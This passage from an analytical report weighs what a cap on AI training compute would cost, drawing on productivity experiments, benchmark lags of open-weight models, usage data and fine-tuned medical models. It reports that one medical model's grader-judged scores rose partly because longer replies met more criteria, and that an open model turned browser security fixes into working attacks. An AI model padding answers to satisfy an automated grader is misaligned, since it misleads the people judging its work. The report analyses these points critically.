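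Slower translators gained more from stronger models. Merali split the group by how long each person took over the unaided text. Each tenfold increase in compute saved the slower half 21.1% of their time and the faster half 4.9%, though the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One ten-minute text is a crude test of skill, but *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In that experiment, 1,174 adults solved a business problem with or without an AI assistant, and access to AI narrowed the gap between education groups. If the pattern holds generally, most of the loss from a cap would fall on less skilled workers.

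### Consultants, data analysts and managers

The second paper, Merali (2025), has the same main title as the first, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, and the same design, but its tasks were longer and more varied. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers took part, most of them recruited through the research platform Prolific after a screening that rejected about 90% of applicants. The nine tasks, three for each profession, took about 26 minutes each on average. In one, a manager had to correct a junior analyst's error-filled report on opening a textile factory in Greece. Others involved choosing a steel supplier or computing confidence intervals for a website trial. Graders with over five years' experience in the field marked the results out of seven. Participants earned $15 per task, or $30 if their grade was five or higher.

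Participants again had one of thirteen models or none. This time the models ranged from Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Access to any model raised the average grade by 0.6 points. Merali also reports that basic earnings per minute rose by 81%, but that figure depends on an adjusted baseline. The unadjusted averages in his tables rose by 50%. Average time per task fell by only 6%, which could be chance. Earnings per minute can rise much more than average time falls if some people finish very quickly.

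Merali then compared models by release date. Each year of progress cut task time by about 8%, with an interval from 0.5% to 15%. This regression includes the workers without AI, whom he treated as though they had a model from November 2022. Part of the 8% may therefore reflect the effect of having a model at all.

To separate compute from methods, Merali ran another regression on 316 AI-assisted tasks. Ten times more compute cut time by about 6%, but the interval runs from 16% faster to 6% slower. He combined this with growth in training compute of about 6.1-fold a year:

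total yearly gain = 12 × 0.0069 = 0.083
gain from compute = log10(6.1) × 0.0608 = 0.048
remainder = 0.083 − 0.048 = 0.035

Merali calls the remainder algorithmic progress, although it also includes better data and users' growing experience. His abstract gives the split as 56% compute and 44% algorithms, while his discussion gives 58% and 42%, which matches the arithmetic. The discrepancy is trivial compared with the uncertainty, since the interval for compute puts its share of the gain anywhere from below zero to above 100%.

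A deeper problem with the split is that Merali randomised which worker got which model, but not how developers built the models. Larger models tend to be newer and better trained, and the compute regression does not hold release date fixed, so some of the gain it attributes to compute may come from better methods. The translators' 12.3% has the same problem. There are also only thirteen models to compare, however many tasks people complete.

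When Merali registered the study in May 2025, the plan was to include sixteen models and 250 professionals from five professions, including solicitors and software engineers. The published study has twice as many participants but fewer professions and models. Registration guards against choosing the analysis after seeing the results, and changes this large weaken that protection.

#### Tasks that needed tools

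Some tasks required participants to use other software, for instance to build a project timeline in a spreadsheet. AI added only $0.34 a minute to total earnings on these tasks, compared with $1.58 on purely analytical ones. Newer models also seemed to help less with them, with a year of progress cutting time by 4.8%, compared with 10.7% for analytical tasks. This second difference is fragile, because the figures were 9.6% and 10.5% after Merali controlled for participants' backgrounds, and the first was still indistinguishable from zero. Participants also had only a text chat window, and the model could not operate the software itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about current agents, which can operate software.

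#### Better models did not produce better reports

On the analytical tasks, Merali also had graders score what each model wrote without human help. Ten times more training compute raised those scores by 0.51 points, and the best models scored above six, while people working without a model averaged 3.5. Yet people working with a model scored about 4.35 regardless of which model they used, because they improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse.

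The experiment does not show why. Participants had no financial reason to aim above five, and some may not have recognised a good draft. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, offer another possible explanation, using a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects. In the model, a stronger AI raises total output if the worker judges the AI correctly, but a worker who overrates it reduces their own effort too much, and over some range a stronger AI then lowers total output. Qi and Wang do not test whether this happened in the experiment.

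The flat result is also uncertain, because its interval extends to a gain of 0.27 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is more than the 0.25 points that the translators gained. If the result holds, a cap would reduce quality only slightly where people rewrite everything a model produces. Quality would fall more where an employer lets the model do the whole job. At 0.51 points per tenfold increase, a model trained with 500 times less compute would score 1.4 points lower out of seven.

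### From a compute gap to hours of work

The same conversion works for time. If each tenfold increase leaves 87.7% of the previous task time, a model with R times less compute multiplies the time by

(1 / 0.877)^(log10 R)

A 10^24 FLOP model is trained with 500 times less compute than a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and log10(500) is 2.70. A job would therefore take 1.140^2.70, or about 1.43, times as long with the capped model. A job that takes an hour with the frontier model would take about 86 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for three caps and each of Merali's estimates.

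| Estimate used | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^26 | 95% interval at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators, average time | 43% longer | 25% longer | 10% longer | 14% to 81% longer |
| Translators, logarithm of time | 29% longer | 17% longer | 7% longer | 6% to 56% longer |
| Consultants, analysts and managers | 18% longer | 11% longer | 4% longer | 14% shorter to 61% longer |

The figures in the first column are extrapolations. A factor of 500 is wider than the range Merali tested with translators, and a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 has about 80 times the compute of his average model. The figures may overstate the loss for translating a single paragraph, which may take some minimum time because somebody has to read the text however good the draft is. On harder work, the loss could be larger than the figures suggest if the smaller model fails completely, in which case no percentage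 describes it. The second experiment covered newer models, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The meta-analysis *AutoAnalysis* (2026) gives some reason to expect such a threshold. Across experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did much better than people without it when the AI alone outperformed people alone, but no better when people outperformed the AI. A capped model could therefore be almost as useful as a frontier model to a beginner and useless to an expert.

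### Yearly gains if only methods improve

If training compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the rate in Merali's remainder, task times would fall by about 3.5% a year instead of 8%. After five years, a job that takes an hour today would take 50 minutes, compared with 40 if compute had also kept growing. After ten years, the figures would be 42 and 26 minutes.

Merali projects the productivity gain for the US economy by multiplying the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), the productivity gain on those tasks and labour's share of costs (57%). With the 81% gain on tasks that he attributes to existing models, the result is 9%. If task times also fall by 8% a year until the middle of the ten-year period, the gain on tasks rises to 175% and the result to 20%. If compute stops growing and task times fall by only 3.5% a year, the result is 13%. On these figures, halting the growth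 of compute would forgo about seven percentage points of productivity over ten years, and halting all model progress about eleven. These estimates are fragile because they depend on the 81% figure and assume that half-hour tasks represent the rest of the exposed work. The same formula gave 7% in the revised translator paper.

Methods might also improve more slowly, because researchers usually test new ones by training models, and the MIRI draft restricts algorithmic research as well as compute. More importantly, better methods would speed up people who already have a pre-pause frontier model only once those methods produced a stronger model. Further training of the old models, within the post-training cap, could give users some improvements sooner.

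### Workers who keep the pre-pause frontier

Merali assigned each participant one model. During a pause, workers could choose among existing models, so the 43% longer task time applies only to people who cannot use a frontier model. For everyone else, the experiments are more useful for estimating the benefit they would forgo. A model trained with ten times the compute of the best existing one would cut task time by another 12% at the translators' rate, or 6% at the second experiment's rate, if either rate still holds at that scale.

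Some of the performance gains expected from better models could instead come from workers becoming more skilled with existing ones. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites research in which improving users' skill with AI raised performance more than upgrading them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did. A pause would give workers years to develop that skill with the models they already have.

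A US export-control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from 12 June 2026. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that scores 10.8 points lower on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of these developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared them with 8,908 Opus 4.8 users. She measured the share of their pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that were merged within seven days. The share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

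Hua also examined five ordinary model upgrades and found no significant rise in that share. In a separate comparison over six upgrades, developers who switched completed 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. The interval includes gains as large as the 8% a year in Merali's second experiment.

The share of accepted changes had little room to rise. About 93% of the developers' pull requests were already accepted before Fable 5 appeared, and developers merged 95% of a sample of 2,019 themselves. A merge therefore shows mostly that the developer was satisfied, not whether the change was harder, better written or quicker to make. Developers also had Fable 5 for only three days before losing it, hardly long enough to start giving it work that Opus 4.8 could not do. Hua's result is good evidence that a short step back from the frontier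 did not disrupt everyday programming, but it cannot show what developers would lose over several years without a new frontier model.

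## Benchmark and usage records of mid-size open-weight models

Benchmarks cover hundreds of models, while experiments with paid professionals can include only a handful. Many of the benchmarked models are small enough to train under one of the proposed caps, so benchmarks show more fully how far such models trail the frontier. Usage records show what people do with these models.

### Models that run on one gaming card

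In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared the best closed models with open-weight models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The small models matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 had the highest overall score of the small models. It is a July 2025 update of Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose pretraining stayed below the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The table compares the update with o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, and GPT-5, released about a week after the update.

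| Measure | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 (July 2025) | o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 53 | 52 | 69 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71% | 75% | 85% |
| MMLU-Pro | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| LMArena rating | 1,382 | 1,398 | 1,461 |

On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, the small model caught up with o1 in just under eight months. On the other three measures, it was still slightly behind o1 but ahead of every model from October 2024 or earlier in Epoch's table, so the lag was a little over eight months.

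LMArena ratings come from people who vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, people should prefer its answer with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

GPT-5's 79-point lead implies that people would have preferred its answer 61% of the time and the small model's about four times in ten, even though the small model was 16 points behind on the index.

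The April version of the same Qwen model had scored 42 on the index. Qwen3-32B, with ten times the training compute, scored 44. If Alibaba built the July update on the same pretrained network, post-training alone added 11 points, and a cap on total compute would hardly hinder that kind of improvement. But some of that gain may not carry over to real work. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the practical lag may be longer than 6 to 12 months.

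### Scores under the two lower caps in 2026

Epoch AI's broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. In October 2025, it had estimated the gap at three months and 7 points.

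The four-month figure describes roughly what developers could do under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, because the strongest open models for which Epoch lists training compute took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. It is weak evidence about a cap of 10^24. The table shows the two caps separately, using Epoch's scores. The last column gives the time since a closed model first scored higher. This is a minimum, because an earlier closed model may also have done so.

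| Model | Released | Training compute | ECI | Points behind the best model at release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash (35B-A3B) | February 2026 | probably below 10^24 | 144.9 | 11.8 | 10 months (o3) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | 7.0 | 7 months (o3) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | 6.0 | 6 months (GPT-5) |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | not listed | 151.6 | 6.1 | 5 months (Gemini 3 Pro) |

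Epoch gives no training compute for Qwen 3.5 Flash, but the model's name indicates about 3 billion active parameters. Its training compute would be below 10^24 FLOP unless Alibaba trained it on more than 56 trillion tokens, about 1.5 times the size of the Qwen3 corpus. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, would be below 10^25 FLOP unless Moonshot used over 70% more compute than it did for K2.5.

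On this evidence, a model under the lower cap trails the frontier by about twice as many points as a model under the higher cap. The uncertainty is large. Epoch's interval for Qwen 3.5 Flash runs from 141 to 151, so the model could be anywhere from slightly weaker than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to slightly stronger than GPT-5.

Epoch's average of four months also looks low beside its own scores. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Five to seven months seems a fairer estimate for the larger open models, and it agrees with two later results on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. In September 2026, open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, where the top score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. In October, they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity,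 where the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 also turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each. So an open model that is behind the frontier can still do difficult technical work, some of it harmful.

### Why private tests show a longer lag

Anyone can download the questions of a public benchmark, so developers may train a model on them by accident, or train it on similar questions until its score rises. The owner of a private benchmark keeps the questions secret, which makes both harder.

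*How far behind are open models?* (2026) measures how long open models take to match closed ones. Its team includes Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs WeirdML, a private test of machine-learning programming. The paper divides each of 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, into score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model to reach each threshold and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

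From about 110 such measurements, they estimate that open models are now four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Public benchmarks therefore understate the lag by almost a factor of two. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

Some of the difference has other causes. All three benchmarks the team classes as reasoning tests are private, so private tests may show a longer lag partly because they cover harder material. Owners of private tests often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, counts as private here, but OpenAI had access to most of the problems, which may have helped closed models. On several public tests, developers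 reported their own scores. The team also let Claude Opus 4.7 decide which measurements to accept, though they overruled it in several cases.

The factor of two is therefore rough, but the team suspects that the lag on real work is even larger, because even private benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* (2026) similarly argues that many of the most impressive recent frontier advances do not show up on public benchmarks. If the same factor applied to small models, Epoch's lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on a gaming card would become about 11 to 22 months.

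### How many everyday questions a small model can answer

A lag of a year or more matters little to someone whose questions were already easy for last year's models. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how common such questions are. They tested over 20 models, nearly all with at most 20 billion active parameters, on half a million real ChatGPT prompts and half a million reasoning questions, many of them scientific. They also used two multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and the more specialised SuperGPQA. Each query received one reply, with no follow-up.

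Their main result is that local models, which run on a user's own machine, can handle 88.7% of these queries. But they counted a query as handled if any one of the models got it right, and a user would not know which model to believe. On MMLU-Pro, where each question has ten options, if twenty models guessed independently, at least one would be right 88% of the time.

The best single local model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, handled 71%, the unweighted average of its results on the four sets of questions: 89% on the ChatGPT prompts, 65% on the reasoning questions, 80% on MMLU-Pro and 52% on SuperGPQA. The last two, both exams, make up half of the average but less than 4% of the questions, so 89% is the more relevant number for ordinary chat.

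Even the 89% figure depends on a lenient comparison. An AI judge, GPT-4o, compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B and counted a tie as a success. Qwen3-235B is an open model, so the result shows that a smaller open model can usually equal a larger one on everyday prompts. It doesn't show how often people would notice the difference from GPT-5. Elsewhere, the paper gives the best local model's rate on the same prompts as only 78%.

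Few of the models tested would fit under the MIRI ceiling. The table lists average scores across the four question sets alongside training compute, which is estimated with the 6ND rule for the Qwen models.

| Model | Training compute | Queries answered adequately |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9 × 10^23 | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.8 × 10^24 | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.2 × 10^24 | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | 71% |
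| Qwen3-32B | 7.1 × 10^24 | 70% |

Within the Qwen family, eight times more compute raised the share from half to 70%. Qwen3-4B understates what a model trained under a 10^24 compute cap could do, since Qwen3-30B-A3B used less compute and scored far better on other tests.

Most of the researchers work at Stanford University. Two work at Together AI, a company that sells access to open models and so has a commercial interest in the finding.

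### Where smaller models fall furthest behind

The difficulty of a question matters more than its subject. At least one of the small models that Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested gave an adequate answer to 99% of everyday prompts about architecture and engineering, but to 41% of reasoning questions from the same field.

These models are also weak at recalling obscure facts. On SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines, gpt-oss-120b correctly answered 73% of the questions related to computing and mathematics, but 36% of those on arts and entertainment and 30% of those on food preparation. A model can work out many mathematical answers, but it has to remember how a particular industrial process works. Some of the variation between subjects may also reflect harder questions. The frontier models of 2025 scored about 67% on the whole exam, 15 points above gpt-oss-120b. Their lead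 was only 7 points on MMLU-Pro, which tests more widely taught subjects.

Small models do worst on agentic tasks, which require planning, using software tools and acting on the results over many steps. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small follow-up with models released as late as 2026 on two agentic benchmarks, GAIA (165 assistant tasks that require tools) and Terminal-Bench 2 (80 command-line tasks).

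| Model | GAIA | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6% | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.5% | – |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 16.4% | 39.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 30.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | – | 29.1% |

A model that answers most everyday questions adequately can evidently fail at nine out of ten longer tasks. The table cannot show how much of that failure comes from limited training compute, because the researchers tested no closed models. Qwen3-235B also did no better than Qwen3-30B despite about seven times the training compute, so the software that ran the agents may have limited both. The researchers call the exercise a sanity check.

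METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a model can complete with 50% success. According to a reader's comment under *How far behind are open models?*, METR's estimate for the November 2025 version of Kimi K2 was 58 minutes, about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. At 80% success, Kimi's estimate fell to 15 minutes. On Epoch's general index, the same Kimi model was clearly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 145.6 to 142.0. Its results on ordinary tests therefore overstated its ability to complete long tasks.

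The comment also cites a 2026 evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, scored 46%, compared with 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. These figures are second-hand, and the models are larger than a 10^24 cap would probably allow. Still, the results suggest that even the best open models can be much further behind on unfamiliar problems, which are common in research, than an 8-point gap on a general index implies.

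### What people use open models for

OpenRouter sells developers access to several hundred open and closed models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by OpenRouter staff and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analyses more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic. It reports that open models had reached about a third of usage by late 2025.

About 52% of the tokens open models handled were for roleplay, a category that covers interactive fiction, games and adult content. The researchers suggest that open models attract roleplay users because they are easier to customise and often have weaker content filters. Programming made up another 15% to 20% of open-model tokens. Across all models on the platform, programming grew from 11% to over half of tokens during 2025, and closed models handled most of it. The categories come from software that labelled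 about 0.25% of prompts, so small differences between them mean little.

Among open models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share, while medium models, with 15 to 70 billion, went from almost nothing to a substantial market after Alibaba released Qwen2.5 Coder 32B in November 2024. These size classes don't correspond to compute caps, since Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B both count as medium.

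DeepSeek's models handled 14.4 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025, 43% of the total for the ten most-used open developers. Most of that traffic went to DeepSeek-V3 and R1. A developer could train successors to these models under a 10^25 FLOP cap, but not under a 10^24 FLOP cap with the same methods.

OpenRouter's records miss everyone who runs a model on their own machine. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, cites this gap in criticising the conclusion that small models are in decline, and Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that total use of small models may have grown. The platform's customers are also mostly people who enjoy comparing models or want to save money. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz puts open models' share at 69% in a more recent snapshot of OpenRouter traffic. He is a venture investor, and the figure covers only traffic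 he could assign to a named open or closed model. It is therefore weak evidence about the wider market, but it suggests that open models have gained share since 2025.

### The savings that users leave unclaimed

If open models are good enough for so many tasks, people who pay for closed ones may be wasting money. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) describes a working paper in which Nagle and Daniel Yue, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, estimated how much. According to MIT Sloan, they used OpenRouter data from May to September 2025.

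Closed models accounted for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, as ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors* reports. From those shares, a token from a closed model earned six times as much as one from an open model:

(96 / 80) ÷ (4 / 20) = 6

According to Conffab's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, open models reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones at release and cost 87% less to run. Nagle and Yue calculate that average spending would fall by more than 70% if customers switched wherever an open model was both better and cheaper. Extended to the whole market, the saving would be about $25 billion a year.

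The estimate relies on benchmarks to rank models, and the private tests above suggest that benchmarks overstate the quality of open models. Some customers who seem to be overpaying may have noticed a difference in quality that the scores don't capture. Others may stay with a supplier out of habit, or because switching takes staff time. Extending results from OpenRouter, where switching is unusually easy, to the whole market adds more uncertainty. Nagle is also, as TFiR notes, chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which exists to promote open-source software.

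All of the $25 billion in savings would come from models that already exist, so it belongs to W0, the world with only pre-pause models. If customers ignore cheap models that are already available, they may be slow to adopt new ones too, which would reduce the marginal benefit of sub-cap training.

### What a new small model adds

When people can still use a pre-pause frontier model, a weaker model trained below the compute cap helps only if it is cheaper or runs where the frontier model can't.

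Small models can cut costs even for people who still use a larger one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80 million queries in which a router sent easy questions to small models on desktop computers and the rest to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. With a router that chose correctly 80% of the time, total cost fell by 59% and energy use by 64%. These small models already exist, so a pause would not remove this saving. Training below the cap would increase it by raising the share of questions that small models can answer.

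The best local model in the study handled 23% of queries in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 71% in 2025. Training compute also rose: the 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B, took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the 2025 model, gpt-oss-120b, took about four times as much. Under a fixed cap, developers would have to do without the part of the gain that came from the extra compute.

New small models have a clearer use where data must stay private. A clinic that keeps its records in-house already has a strong option in gpt-oss-120b, which fits in the memory of a 128-gigabyte desktop computer. Six months after gpt-oss-120b, Qwen 3.5 Flash scored four points higher on Epoch's index, and it needs much less memory. It probably used a fifth of the training compute or less. The uncertainty intervals of the two scores overlap, and the comparison does not account for any help from stronger teacher models. If the comparison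 holds, clinics and similar users could benefit from training below the cap within the first year of a pause, even with a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

A compute cap reduces benefits least where the device already limits the model. On an iPhone 16 Pro, a compressed version of Qwen3-4B handled 38% of the test queries and took 37 seconds per query, while the same compressed model handled 44.5% on a desktop. No frontier model fits on a phone, so almost any improvement in models that do fit benefits someone without a connection. Even under a 10^24 FLOP cap, the phone's memory would limit the quality of a 4-billion-parameter model more than the cap would.

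Control is the hardest advantage to quantify. Users had no say when the US directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, but nobody could have taken away an open model stored on their own machine. Owners can also customise such a model for their own work. Open models released before the pause already provide both lasting access and customisation, although the MIRI draft would limit how far anyone could retrain them.

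Some people also prefer a weaker model for certain jobs. One programmer commenting on *How far behind are open models?* had access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chose Qwen3.6 27B, because the smaller model automated the dull work while forcing them to supervise the code closely.

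## Head-to-head tests of models fine-tuned for one field

A hospital or laboratory can fine-tune an existing model for its own field when no general model meets its needs. A pause would restrict such fine-tuning less than any other kind of training. How much this matters depends on whether the fine-tuned model can do anything that the strongest general model can't.

### How far the post-training cap reaches

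The MIRI draft limits further training of a pre-pause model to 10^23 FLOP. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, the 6ND rule turns this into

D = 10^23 / (6 × 37 billion) ≈ 450 billion tokens

Under the cap, a model with 400 billion active parameters could train on about 42 billion tokens, which is a large amount for fine-tuning. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, in one stage of building R1, fine-tuned the model twice on 800,000 worked answers of perhaps 8,000 tokens each. That is 13 billion tokens in total, and training on them would take 3% of the compute the cap allows. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires no approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP, so this stage would not have needed it.

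Reinforcement learning uses more compute because the model has to write many answers to each question so that training can reward the good ones. The cap might have stopped DeepSeek-R1, depending on which figures are right. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* multiplied 8,000 training steps by 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer. The result is about 2 trillion tokens and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the cap. But Epoch took the numbers of questions per step and answers per question from DeepSeek's earlier work, and named this as its biggest source of uncertainty.

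DeepSeek later disclosed its chip hours in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, its first reasoning model, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Epoch's figure now looks too high, because those chips could have performed only 3.6 × 10^23 operations in 198 hours even at their full 16-bit speed. For estimates based on chip hours, the table uses 30% of peak speed. The table also includes three runs by other developers. Two are from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* and one, DeepScaleR, is from *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026).

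| Reinforcement-learning run | Basis of estimate | FLOP | Share of the 10^23 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | 460 million tokens | 4 × 10^19 | 0.04% |
| DeepScaleR | 3,800 A100-hours | 1.3 × 10^21 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41,000 H800-hours | 4 × 10^22 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 H800-hours | 1.1 × 10^23 | 108% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 H100-hours | 1.5 × 10^23 | 150% |

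The largest open reasoning runs of early 2025 were therefore close to the cap. Slightly lower chip utilisation would put R1-Zero under it. The draft sets its limit per run, and its articles on definitions and training have no rule for adding successive runs together. If inspectors added R1-Zero to R1, the total would be about 50% over the cap.

Frontier developers have used far more compute for reinforcement learning. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that companies were raising their spending on it to hundreds of millions of dollars, which Epoch converts to around 10^26 FLOP. The cap would rule out such runs, though the loss may be smaller than a thousandfold difference in compute suggests. Ord found in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning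 compute. If that ratio holds at smaller steps, users could replace a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning by using ten times as much compute on each answer.

Fine-tuning a model for a single field takes far less compute than the cap allows. The South Korean internet company NAVER built a 31-billion-parameter medical model using roughly 50,000 questions for reinforcement learning. Under the cap, a model of that size could generate about 40 million answers of 10,000 tokens each, or 800 per question.

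### Early attempts in finance and medicine

BloombergGPT, a 2023 model with 50 billion parameters, was an early test of specialisation. Bloomberg trained it on a mix of financial and general text, and it clearly outperformed earlier models on financial tasks, according to *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). But GPT-4, which came out the same month as BloombergGPT and had no special financial training, did better on most of the public financial tests that researchers gave to both.

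In medicine, developers usually continued the pretraining of an open general model on medical articles. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten such language models with the models they were built from. The two models in each pair had the same size and design, so only the medical training differed. The researchers also chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that works well for one model can work badly for another.

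With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models did significantly better than their originals in 26.7% of comparisons on questions about clinical notes, significantly worse in 56.7%, and tied in the rest. When the researchers fine-tuned both models of each pair on the test's own training questions, the medical models gained an average of 1.6% on medical knowledge questions and showed no significant gain on clinical notes. Two medical models that also read images did not consistently beat their originals either.

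Jeong and colleagues suggest that the general models may already have trained on the same medical text. Most of the adapted models used articles from PubMed, a public database that any developer can include in pretraining. The result is strong evidence against continued pretraining on public text, but it provides little evidence about private data or reinforcement learning, which most of the adapted models did not use.

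### A medical model against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes how NAVER used newer methods to further train Google's open Gemma-4-31B on simulated consultations, exam questions and published cases. The table gives scores with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

| Test | Gemma-4-31B | KMed-31B | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 23.8 | 51.5 | 42.3 | 36.1 |
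| HealthBench Professional | 42.0 | 59.2 | 69.2 | 66.5 |
| MedXpertQA (hard exam questions) | 58.6 | 58.6 | 62.3 | 59.5 |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge (published cases) | 78.0 | 77.9 | 88.9 | 87.7 |
| NEJM AI (specialist board exams) | 79.5 | 79.8 | 85.1 | 85.1 |

The fine-tuned model beats both general models on one of the five tests, and that win is doubtful. The two HealthBench tests use conversations about health, and another AI model checks each reply against a list of criteria written by doctors. Longer replies tend to meet more criteria. In one of NAVER's training experiments, correcting for length cut a score on HealthBench Hard from 50.5 to 31.9. Training with a different reward, which encouraged the model to cover every criterion, raised the raw score to 56.2 but lowered the corrected score to 3.8. NAVER acknowledges that correcting for length changes the ranking on HealthBench Hard.

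Padding explains only part of the improvement. In the version without step-by-step reasoning, the accuracy score on HealthBench Hard rose from 35 to 44, while the context-awareness score rose from 9 to 36. NAVER had trained the model on conversations in which the patient left out information, using example replies that asked for it or questioned a mistaken premise. Training changed how the model conducts a consultation much more than it changed the model's medical knowledge, and exam scores hardly moved.

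NAVER built KMed-31B by training a separate specialist for each kind of task, then merging them through distillation. The specialists are a good test of narrow reinforcement learning. On the four exam and case tests, the best specialist gained only one to three points over Gemma-4, although every training question had an answer that a program could check. The consultation specialist had no single right answers to learn from. It trained first on 50,000 example replies written by another model, Kimi K3, and then by reinforcement learning against lists of criteria. It gained 22 points on HealthBench Professional, about 8 from the example replies and 14 from reinforcement learning, and reached 59.6, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 62.4 without step-by-step reasoning. Checkable answers make training easier, but the gain depends more on how badly the original model does the task. Merging lost some of the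 consultation specialist's gain, and the combined model scored 50.2 on the same test.

KMed-31B is most useful to a clinic that must keep its records on site and can only run a model of about this size. It scores 59 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 42 for Gemma-4 and 69 for Claude Opus 5, though the caveat about length applies here too. NAVER tested the model only on benchmarks, not on patients.

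### Scans, slides and a 4-billion-parameter model

Small fine-tuned models outperform general models more clearly on data that was rare in the general models' training. Google's MedGemma 1.5, which is based on Gemma 3, has only 4 billion parameters. A model of that size would need more than 40 trillion training tokens to reach the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, so a developer could train one from scratch under the ceiling unless negotiators also counted the larger teacher models that Google used. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares it with Gemini 3 Pro, a far larger general model.

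| Task | Measure | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing questions (MedQA) | accuracy | 69.1 | 95.1 |
| Skin conditions | accuracy | 73.5 | 84.0 |
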